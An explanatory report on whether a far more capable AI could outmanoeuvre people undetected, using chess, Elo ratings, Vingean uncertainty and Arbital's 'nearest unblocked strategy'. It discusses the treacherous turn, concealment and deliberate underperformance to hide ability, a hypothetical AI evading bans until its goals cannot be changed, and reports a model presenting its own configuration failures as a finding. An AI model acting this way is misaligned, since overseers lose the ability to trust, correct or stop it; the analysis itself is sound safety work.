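# Whether a far more capable agent could outmanoeuvre people undetected, and how far human intuition about it can be trusted

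## What exactly is being claimed?

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI far more capable than people could work against them in ways they would neither foresee nor notice, and that anyone who feels sure they would see through it is mistaken. The best-known versions of this argument are in two books, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the starker *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

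Bostrom imagines an AI with what he calls "cognitive superpowers". According to *AI could defeat all of us combined*, his view is that such an AI could come up with better plans than humans can imagine and make sure never to attempt a takeover that humans might detect and stop. The piece then argues that much weaker AIs could be dangerous too.

*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A human opponent can't predict its moves, because that would take at least Stockfish's skill, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI that acts in the real world: as it gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals. Their chapter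 on a fight between humanity and such an AI is titled "We'd Lose". Its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, is a little milder, describing trying to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligent AI as "a dicey affair".

### Four claims in one

Put like this, the argument sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four:

1. People cannot predict the agent's moves.
2. The agent will nevertheless tend to get what it wants.
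3. People will not notice its plan under way.
4. People could not stop it once they noticed.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose a shopkeeper who is bad with figures employs a bookkeeper who is very good with them. She can't predict what he will write in the ledger this month. But she also couldn't predict the erratic entries of a bookkeeper who drank, and those entries would gain him nothing, so unpredictability by itself is no sign of success.

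Now suppose the bookkeeper wants a raise and is shrewd enough to get one. His employer couldn't have guessed which arguments he would use, but he makes them openly. Suppose instead that he steals from the takings, and she notices nothing for three years, until the bank calls about an odd transfer. Although he hid the theft very well, she easily ends it that afternoon by taking his name off the account.

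If the bookkeeper had spent those years becoming the only person who knew the passwords and the suppliers, she might catch him in the act and still be unable to sack him. The four claims therefore don't form a simple chain, because he needs only to stay hidden until he has finished or be impossible to remove once she finds him. The summary of Bostrom's view has the same structure, since an AI that avoids only those attempts that people might detect *and* stop could still use a plan that they detect but can't stop. A critic who shows that people would notice something must also show that they could stop it, and a proponent who shows that an AI could hide something for a while must also show that it could hide it until it had finished or until people could no longer stop it.

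Separating the claims also makes it easier to see what each piece of evidence supports. Chess is decent evidence that a person can rightly expect to lose without being able to predict the opponent's moves, which is called Vingean uncertainty. It is much weaker evidence about concealment, because both players can see the whole board. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. This requires concealment first and superior force afterwards, and chess has no equivalent of the first stage. Two common replies, "I would notice" and "we would switch it off", also answer different claims, so the first could be wrong even if the second is right.

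### The assumption about goals

The shopkeeper needn't worry about any of this if her bookkeeper is honest. She hired him because he can do things with figures that she can't follow. The argument about AI similarly depends on the agent having goals that conflict with ours. Such a conflict can arise without malice, whenever the agent wants something people would prevent it from having if they could.

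An agent whose goals conflicted with people's would try to resist their efforts to stop it, and a more capable agent would resist more effectively. This separates the worry from ordinary worries about dangerous technology. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) draws the contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay where it is.

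Whether AI systems will have such goals is a separate dispute. Carlsmith keeps it separate by breaking the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are capable, make plans and understand power;
- there are strong incentives to build them;
- systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway;
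- some of the systems that people deploy do seek power in harmful ways;
- this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control;
- that loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The four claims about outmanoeuvring bear mostly on whether AI systems that seek power would get it, which is one step in Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith put the probability that every step holds at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. A reader could accept all four claims and still give a low probability because they expect AI systems to have acceptable goals. Another reader could expect bad goals but think the AI systems would fail to gain power.

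People on both sides of the debate separate the question of whether an AI would have the wrong goals from the question of whether it would succeed in pursuing them. The key points that open MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) list separately that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. A sceptical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls their thesis unproven and treats the difficulty of giving AI the right goals and the success of a misaligned AI as separate open questions. The four claims presuppose that the AI's goals conflict with people's, and the discussion below takes that conflict as given.

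### How much more capable is "far more capable"?

In this report, *superintelligence* means an agent that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field that matters. Most published definitions are close to this one, but some are stricter than others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in *Book review*, apply the word to any AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", by whatever margin, though they also say they are concerned with machines smarter than humanity collectively. The strictest definition comes from *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It requires a superintelligence to perform better than any and all humans on every cognitive problem.

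The difference between "every human" and "humanity collectively" matters because the people who would have to notice and stop a hidden plan would be working together in companies, security agencies and governments. An AI that could outwit each analyst in an office individually might still fail against all of them working together. Carlsmith accepts that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, but points out that AI systems could also form groups and build technology.

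A *capability gap* is the difference in ability between two agents, measured where possible by how often one beats the other. Chess players have a standard way of doing this, the Elo rating. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the score that the stronger one should expect. For a lead of d points:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and 800 gives 0.99. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10^(d/400), where d is the lead, so it is ten to one at 400 points and grows tenfold with every further 400. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, at about 3500. The best human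 ratings in history are a little under 2900. With a gap of some 600 points, the strongest human ever should expect to score about three points in a hundred games against AlphaZero.

Expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 0.64 could come from 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or from 28 wins and 72 draws, in which case the weaker player never wins. The larger limitation is that a rating only describes results in one game against one pool of opponents, and there is no Elo rating for evading an audit.

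If "more capable" just means "wins more often", then the claim that a more capable agent tends to get what it wants is true by definition. Carlsmith avoids this by using "more intelligent" to mean better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and so on, and explicitly not better at achieving objectives. Whether those abilities bring control over the world is then a factual question. In chess the answer is clear, because past games predict future ones very well. Outside chess, we have to assume that a lead on tasks we can score carries over to a contest that nobody has ever held.

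That supposition is reasonable up to a point, but it doesn't hold automatically. People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and that a superintelligence would control the fate of humans in the same way. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of how AI is built. A large gap in ability doesn't always give the abler side much power over the other, so anyone making the argument needs a reason to think that AI would relate to humans as humans do to chimpanzees, rather than as chimpanzees do to mice.

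### Where AI stands in late 2026

No existing AI system meets the definition of a superintelligence. Current systems are better than people in some fields and worse in others, and it's often hard to guess which. In 2026 they solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Yet the best model in mid-2026 matched the work of paid professionals on only 15.8% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, has called Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

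Results in games are similarly mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires long-term planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the leading models could barely win a run at first, but six months later they won more than nine in ten at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of its runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

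The most useful test here is one that Epoch ran on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the background a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards on average. It counts 65% as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from a person. In one failure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

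Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Those two roughly tie on the index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Here, how models ranked on easily scored tasks was a poor guide even to how well they did ordinary office work.

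The models in Epoch's tests do not yet have the advantage over people that the argument describes. An agent carrying out a long plan against people who would stop it if they knew has to judge which of its own results to trust, spot its own mistakes, and get things right without a second attempt. The models were bad at roughly these things, even by the standard of competent employees, which is far below that of the best humans in every field. But the tests measured research and design work, not deception or hacking, where the same models could be relatively stronger or weaker.

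Uneven ability does not by itself make an agent safe. Chess engines still misjudge certain positions, declaring a win where careful analysis finds a draw. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* gives an example and points out that Stockfish still beats every human, so an AI could beat people without being better than them at everything. Its opponents benefit from its weaknesses only if they can find them and steer towards them. Those weaknesses also change over time. Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple chart-making task from their October test because Claude Fable 5.1 was producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

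## Why can we predict the winner but not the moves?

Vingean uncertainty is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem as a young author. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high-school senior, and published it four years later. Its hero is a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory, whose computer-enhanced mind is about as good as a human's. Olson notes in *Singularity*, a review of Vinge's work, that the chimp mostly wants to read.

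Vinge never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. He once tried something similar, but the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints Vinge's account. An author who wants to show a superhuman mind solving a hard problem has to find the solution first. Vinge advised keeping such characters offstage, or showing them as children, in disguise or senile.

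Yudkowsky rephrased this as Vinge's Law, which holds that a character can't be significantly smarter than the author. He allows that authors can cheat a little by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, planting the necessary tools in an earlier chapter, or deciding that a clever-sounding plan works. Real planners can't make a plan work by deciding that it does, and many clever-sounding plans fail in real life.

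Vinge drew a much stronger conclusion. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalls telling an AI conference in 1982 that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". If we brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, he would be up to speed in a day or two, but nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. If people were like goldfish next to a superintelligence, they couldn't forecast anything about it, including that it would win. The idea now named after him is more modest. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects the claim that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

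### Copying a better player

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the rule about characters to real agents. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a club player thinks she can predict Deep Blue. The argument against her goes like this:

1. If she could predict exactly what Deep Blue would play in any position, she could play those moves herself.
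2. She would then play as well as Deep Blue.
3. She doesn't play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So there are positions in which she can't predict its move.

The people who built Deep Blue wanted a program that played chess better than they did, so they had to give up knowing what moves it would play.

The argument only covers what people can predict in time and without a machine's help. With a second copy of Deep Blue, the club player could predict the first one perfectly, and with the copy's help she would also play as well as it does. A reader commenting on the Arbital page correctly points out that a person could even work through the program on paper, though this would take far too long to be useful in a game. People who can run a copy of an AI system on the same inputs are in a better position than a club player without one.

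Yudkowsky addressed why we can predict the result in two essays from October 2008. *Expected Creative Surprises* describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He can only guess at the best move, so his prediction of the next move is the same for both players. He says that believing Kasparov is better means expecting the game to end in one of the very many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The more probability he puts on those positions, the better he thinks Kasparov is.

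His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident enough that they'll reach the airport to get into the car.

The airport example is easier to grasp than the chess one, but the passenger can't predict the turns because he doesn't know the streets. With a map, he could drive there himself, whereas the club player can already see the whole board and lacks the ability to predict the moves. Another reader points out that we can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Predictable results from unpredictable actions are therefore common wherever something keeps correcting its course towards a target, and they don't require a capability gap.

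### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky's comparison of Deep Blue with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue, described on Arbital, shows how the club player can know more about the result than about the moves.

Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. Even if she has no idea what it will play, she can avoid overconfidence by giving each of 20 legal moves 5%. In the long run, moves she gives 5% will come up 5% of the time. If she knows some chess, she'll put most of the probability on a few sensible moves. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to her probabilities, so if she gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

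She now makes the same forecast of the next move for both machines, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. She expects to beat RandomBlue because it plays her guesses, including the bad ones. Suppose that on each turn she gives a total probability of 2% to moves that would be terrible blunders. RandomBlue then has a 55% chance of playing at least one of these blunders in 40 moves, while Deep Blue will almost never play one.

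She should also react differently to a surprising move depending on which machine plays it. Suppose she thinks an obvious capture would give the machine a 60% chance of winning, and a quiet pawn move only 40%. Deep Blue always plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays the pawn move, it must rate that move above the capture and every other legal move. The capture may have a flaw she missed, but that alone wouldn't explain why Deep Blue preferred the pawn move to all the others. The pawn move is probably much better than she thought, and she should rate her own chances lower than she did before Deep Blue played it. If RandomBlue plays the same move in the same position, it has only picked the move at random, so she still has good reason to think the move is weak and should rate her own chances higher.

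But she can't expect every move to bring bad news. Suppose she is 90% sure that Deep Blue will win, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of a surprising move that would raise this to 94%. Then an unsurprising move should lower it to 89%. If she would still be more than 89% sure after an unsurprising move, her original 90% was too low.

There is something odd about her beliefs. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each one given the moves before it:

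P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

If she plays the same way against both machines and gives both the same move probabilities at every point, then any particular game is equally likely against either, so both should win equally often. Her belief that Deep Blue will win and RandomBlue will lose contradicts her move probabilities.

A logically omniscient reasoner, one who could work out every consequence of its beliefs, would spot the contradiction. It would work through every possible game and adjust its probabilities until the moves and the result agreed. The club player can't do this. The average chess position has about 31 legal moves (*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, 2025), so four moves by each side give some 850 billion sequences. She needs a separate belief about the result, based on knowing that Deep Blue will choose its moves to win. The rules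 of chess determine the consequences of each move, but no player knows them all, according to the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A stronger player's surprising move is evidence about consequences the weaker player doesn't know.

The comments on *Belief in Intelligence* contrast Kasparov's chess with a pinball machine. We can't predict the ball's path, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and we can work that out from the probability of each bounce alone. If we had a list of probabilities for Kasparov's moves but couldn't calculate the outcome from them, we would also need to know that he is trying to win in order to predict the result.

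Something close to RandomBlue exists. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained neural networks to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. Such a network gives each possible move a probability. The program can then draw a move at random according to those probabilities, as RandomBlue does, or nearly always play the most likely move. The networks outplayed the people they had learned from only when they nearly always played the most likely move. A network that had learned from players rated no higher than 1000 reached about 1500 this way. Zhang and colleagues also proved, for an idealised case, that drawing moves at random according to the probabilities can never do better than the best of the players the network imitates.

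The same forecasts can produce quite different strengths of play, depending on how the program uses them. This supports one part of Yudkowsky's comparison, that sampling moves from a forecast weakens play. But these networks learned from weak players, whereas RandomBlue is an amateur's imitation of a strong player.

### Yampolskiy's proof and what it rules out

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the copying argument as a formal impossibility result. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. Yampolskiy reused the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

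Like the chess version, the proof applies only if the person predicts unaided and in time to act. It also assumes that anyone who knows what to do can do it. That is true in chess, where moving a piece takes no skill, but someone could predict a surgeon's next cut without being able to make it.

The larger problem is that the conclusion rules out little. The contradiction comes from assuming that she can predict *every* decision, so the proof shows only that she must get some wrong, and she could still predict most of them correctly. Yampolskiy accepts this. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and adds that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

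Someone who can predict most of a stronger player's moves may still be unlikely to predict all of them. If she has a 60% chance of matching each move, independently of the others, she'll get about 24 right over 40 moves, but her chance of getting all 40 right is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. At 95% per move the chance is still only about 13%, and she would need more than 98% per move for an even chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because hits and misses aren't independent in real games. Some positions leave only one sensible move, while others are hard for everyone to predict.

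*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* bears on how well a weaker player can predict a much stronger one's moves. It compares several neural networks that learned from the choices of the chess engine Stockfish, and reports how often each network picked Stockfish's move and how well it played in a tournament against the others.

| Player in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* | Share of Stockfish's moves matched | Tournament rating |
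|---|---|---|
| Weaker imitator, smaller training set | 22% | 1075 |
| Weaker imitator, larger training set | 37% | 1467 |
| Stronger imitator, smaller training set | 41% | 1728 |
| Stronger imitator, larger training set | 49% | 1995 |
| Stockfish itself | 100% | 2689 |

The best of these networks matched nearly half of Stockfish's moves, yet on those ratings it should score only about two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on far more data. Some of their smaller networks picked Stockfish's move in about 63% of test positions. Their largest network reached a tournament rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from. They concluded that perfect copying was "still beyond reach".

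These results support a weaker and more useful form of the copying argument. Players who match more of Stockfish's moves generally play better, but a player can match many of them and still lose nearly every game, because the result depends on which moves she misses. When Zhang and colleagues looked at why sticking to the most likely move helped so much, they found that most of the gain came from a small share of positions. A few decisions seem to determine the result of many games, and a person could predict very well overall while failing on those few.

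*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) provides the best evidence on people. It tested four grandmasters on difficult positions that illustrated ideas found in AlphaZero's play. At first they chose AlphaZero's move in 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% of the positions. After studying its analysis, they matched it in 42%, 58%, 42% and 44% of new positions based on the same ideas. All four improved, which suggests that people can learn to predict a stronger player better than they do at first sight, although each percentage comes from only 12 to 16 positions. The researchers deliberately picked hard positions, so the grandmasters would presumably have matched more of AlphaZero's moves in ordinary games. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. Listing a move as a possibility is easier than predicting it, and may be nearly as useful to someone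 who wants to guard against an opponent.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" doesn't follow from the proof. The passenger on the way to the airport can't predict a single turn, but that doesn't put him in danger. To be safe with an agent, people need to know that none of its likely actions would be disastrous, and they can sometimes know this without knowing which action it will take. The proof doesn't address the harder question of whether they could know this about a superintelligence.

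### When the result is unpredictable too

All of this assumes that the club player is right to expect Deep Blue to win, and that expectation needs its own justification. Yudkowsky says the airport passenger has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. If any of these beliefs is false, he may end up somewhere else.

The goal is the easiest to overlook, because in chess it is nearly always the same. But a grandmaster playing his six-year-old daughter may be trying to lose, and then anyone who bets on his skill will lose money. If we don't know an AI system's goal, the forecast "it will get what it wants" leaves out the most important part. Yampolskiy quotes a comment in which Bostrom suggests looking at the people who will build the first superintelligence. They could influence what it values, so a list of the values they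 are likely to have would narrow down the possible futures. That works only if the system ends up with the values its makers intended, and people who worry about being outmanoeuvred start by assuming that it doesn't.

Even so, we can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Arbital's example is a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could tell that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy and materials, so an observer may be surer of an agent's intermediate steps than of its purpose. We can therefore forecast roughly what a capable agent would try to acquire, but not what the world would look like afterwards.

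We also can't be confident that the stronger player will win if the game is too simple. The nine squares in noughts and crosses can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, and many adults know how to avoid losing. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against one of them. Vinge's Principle excludes such games because it covers only domains too complicated for perfect play. Arbital adds that this exception requires the game to be closed, meaning that nothing outside it affects the result. A player who could bribe or distract her opponent would have other ways to win.

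To predict the winner, we first need a reason to think one player is better. People expected Kasparov to beat Mr. G because he had beaten almost everyone. Deep Blue's programmers had a further reason for confidence, because they had written its search and knew that it compared moves by how likely they were to win. Neither reason applies easily to a superintelligence. No AI system has a record of winning long conflicts against human institutions, and nobody wrote the inner workings of a modern neural network by hand.

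Sceptics often ask proponents how exactly an AI would defeat humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the difficulty of writing concrete stories about this to Vingean uncertainty. That reply is partly fair, because someone about to play Stockfish can't say how she will lose either. But she can point to a great many earlier games in which Stockfish beat people like her. Proponents have no comparable record. The missing details don't refute their case, but Vingean uncertainty doesn't provide other evidence to make up for them.

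The lack of a track record also makes surprises harder to interpret. A strange move from Deep Blue should worry its opponent because she knows how well it plays. With a less familiar agent, she can't tell whether she is facing something like Deep Blue or something like RandomBlue. For example, the odd output limit that GPT-6 Astra chose in its pilot experiment for Epoch was a mistake.

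## Why does blocking the known routes not bound a stronger planner?

Suppose the shopkeeper discovers that her bookkeeper has been writing cheques to himself, and she forbids it but keeps him on. He then writes cheques to a company his cousin owns. She forbids that too, so he gets a real supplier to overcharge her and share the difference with him. Each rule blocks a route she knows about only because he has already used it.

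Proponents of the argument expect people facing a superintelligence to be in her position. People would block every route to its goal that they could think of, then lose to one they hadn't thought of. Whether this happens depends on how many routes remain and how good the planner is at finding them.

### Optimisation power

*Optimisation power* is how strongly an agent can push the world into the few outcomes it prefers, out of all that were possible. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggested measuring it by the size of the target the agent hits. First, rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent likes them. Then count those it likes at least as much as the one it got, and compare that number with the total:

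optimisation power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough, so an outcome among the best one in a thousand counts as about 10 bits, and one among the best one in a million as about 20.

A courier with ten parcels to deliver can visit the ten addresses in 3,628,800 different orders. If only three other orders are at least as quick as the one she picks, her choice is among the best four of 3,628,800, which scores just under 20 bits. An order chosen at random would score less than 3 bits seven times out of eight.

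Planning has the same structure. A *causal path* is a chain of causes and effects leading from an action an agent can take to a result it wants. Most actions don't lead to such a result, so a planner has to search a huge number of possible paths for the few that work.

The measure is more useful as an idea than as a practical tool. In a follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real-world problems. A reader complained that it also depends heavily on the size of the problem. However clever the courier is, she can't score more than about 22 bits, because she has a limited number of orders to choose from. Another complaint was that the measure ignores the resources the search uses, so trying every possibility usually counts as the best method. Yudkowsky responds by dividing by the resources the agent used, and he defines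 intelligence as *efficient* optimisation.

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. A reader of *Optimization* commented that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but at best a wooden bicycle on a desert island. A very clever agent with little to work with may therefore have little optimisation power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several other proposed measures, but the argument about blocked routes relies only on the basic idea of a search for a small target.

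### Ten thousand paths or ten million

Suppose people have blocked every path they could think of, and one in a million of the paths they didn't foresee works. An agent that examines n of these unforeseen paths at random has the following chance of finding at least one that works:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

If one path in a million gets past the precautions, an agent that examines ten thousand paths has about a 1% chance of finding one that works. An agent that examines ten million should expect to find about ten, and will find none only about once in 22,000 searches, so precautions that nearly always stop the first agent will almost never stop the second.

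If people found and blocked half of the remaining working paths, the second agent would still find one more than 99% of the time. They would have to block 999 out of every thousand to reduce its chances to 1%. If they blocked all of them, the agent would find nothing however long it searched, just as no amount of thinking can beat a fair roulette wheel. The figure of one in a million is invented, and nobody knows the real one for any problem that matters here.

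In practice, a good planner looks first where working paths are likely rather than picking paths at random, so it may need to examine far fewer than ten million. But the people trying to stop it also look in likely places and can use computers to search, so they may already have blocked the paths that are easiest to find.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can tell which paths work, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose the agent always recognises a working path, but also mistakes one in a thousand of the others for a working one. From ten million paths, it would get about ten good plans and 10,000 bad ones that look just as good. If it picked one of these at random, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of success. Its error rate would have to fall to one in a million for the plan it picks to have an even chance of working.

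An agent can filter out bad plans if testing them takes little effort. Two independent checks that each let through one bad plan in a thousand will together let through only one in a million. A chess program can play out a line of moves in its own memory, and a programmer can run a program to see whether a change works. But someone who plans to win over a government minister can't rehearse on a copy of the minister, and a failed attempt may put the real one on guard. A larger search should therefore help most in games, mathematics and software, and least where a plan can be tested only by carrying it out. A superintelligence would by definition judge untested plans better than any person does, but not necessarily well enough to succeed.

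### Rich domains

In noughts and crosses, we can check every possibility and be certain we have blocked every way to lose. We can't do this in a *rich domain*, a setting that is too large and irregular for us to search fully and whose known rules don't let us exclude outcomes.

Size alone doesn't make a domain rich. There are more possible chemical reactions than anyone could ever try, yet we know that none turns lead into gold, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk against Bostrom's argument, gives another example. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They worked out whether a reaction between nitrogen nuclei could sustain itself, so they didn't have to imagine every way the explosion might go. They found a satisfactory margin of safety,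 and they were right. They could trust the answer because they understood the relevant laws fairly well.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that such cases are exceptions. Even chess is a rich domain if real people play it in a real room. Besides making good moves, a player could annoy her opponent, bribe him with sweets, drug him, bribe the referees, or switch the pieces while he isn't looking. Blocking every winning line on the board wouldn't stop her from doing any of these.

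Arbital's exact claim is milder than the title. It is that people should think there is at least a one in three chance that they can't imagine all of a superintelligence's strategies, unless its options are about as limited as those of a machine that only reports what follows from the axioms of mathematics. Arbital also notes that an agent can't use every physical effect to control things. A pebble thrown on Earth has a tiny gravitational effect on the Moon, but presumably not even a superintelligence could use it to control anything there.

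Arbital uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for cases where we cannot imagine all the strategies open to an agent. This usually happens because the agent is more capable than we are, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a less capable agent can also surprise people by searching where they have difficulty looking. The article suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are examples of a less capable agent doing this.

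One of the best-known surprises came from an evolutionary algorithm, a process with no understanding that makes random changes to a set of designs, tests the results and keeps the best. The researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used one to try to create an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. It instead produced a radio receiver, which gave a repeating signal by picking one up from a nearby computer.

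The algorithm had no knowledge of radio, but it found a path that its users hadn't foreseen. It didn't need to predict which designs would work, because it could test them on real hardware and failures didn't matter. The path was also fragile, because the receiver relied on signals from a nearby computer and would have been useless in a room without one.

### The air conditioner

An agent is *strongly cognitively uncontainable* if it uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its plan as workable even if we saw it. Arbital's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool his house. He would understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But he wouldn't see from a sketch why an air conditioner would work, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor. Thinking of more plans wouldn't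 help him much, because he could think of the right one and reject it as unworkable.

Chess seems different. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's analysis got better at finding its moves, so they could learn at least some of its ideas. David Manheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, says people can watch AlphaZero's games and follow what it is doing, however alien its style, but he wonders whether superintelligence in general would be like that or could become impossible for people to understand. Chess has few rules and both players know all of them, whereas the 11th-century householder doesn't know some of the rules.

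The air conditioner is a better example of superior knowledge than of superior intelligence. People have air conditioners today because of centuries of experiments, instruments and industry, not because they are born much cleverer than people were in the 11th century. An AI system that learned its physics from human books starts with facts that people already know. To become strongly uncontainable, it would have to discover new ones, either by noticing something in existing data that everyone has missed or by doing experiments. It could perhaps study existing data without anyone noticing, but experiments often take equipment and time.

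*Optimization* points out that we will underestimate the optimisation power of a mind whose beliefs are more accurate than ours. The main sign of this would be that its plans consistently turned out better than we expected. People who recorded their forecasts could spot this, though an agent that wanted to hide its ability would have a reason to do badly on purpose.

### When one path closes

According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when people ban one undesirable path, an agent could take the next best one because it still wants whatever the first path led to. The new path is often very similar to the banned one.

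The page imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and its programmers add a large penalty for that. It then considers cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the official list, and it starts planning research into a new one. They penalise forcing any mind-altering drug on people, so it considers building a separate machine to force drugs on them, then paying humans to do it, and later running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After the last fix, the AI goes back to helping landladies and all seems well. But it keeps improving until the programmers can no longer change its goals against its will, and then it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

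Arbital gives three conditions for this problem:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, so whatever made the banned action attractive also makes similar actions attractive.
- The domain is rich, so people can't list all the similar actions.
- The agent's goal doesn't fully capture what people value.

The third condition explains why a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches. Its programmers can't list all the good moves, but they can specify exactly what counts as a win. People sometimes behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that only just complies with the new law.

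A ban sets the agent back by at most the difference between its best path and its next best. Closing one street may delay a courier by a minute, but closing the only bridge to an island stops her delivering there at all. Blocking can therefore work well if all the paths share a step that people control. The shopkeeper's bans each stopped one kind of theft, but every theft required the bookkeeper to make payments from her account. She can prevent the next one by removing his access to the account, without having to predict how he would do it.

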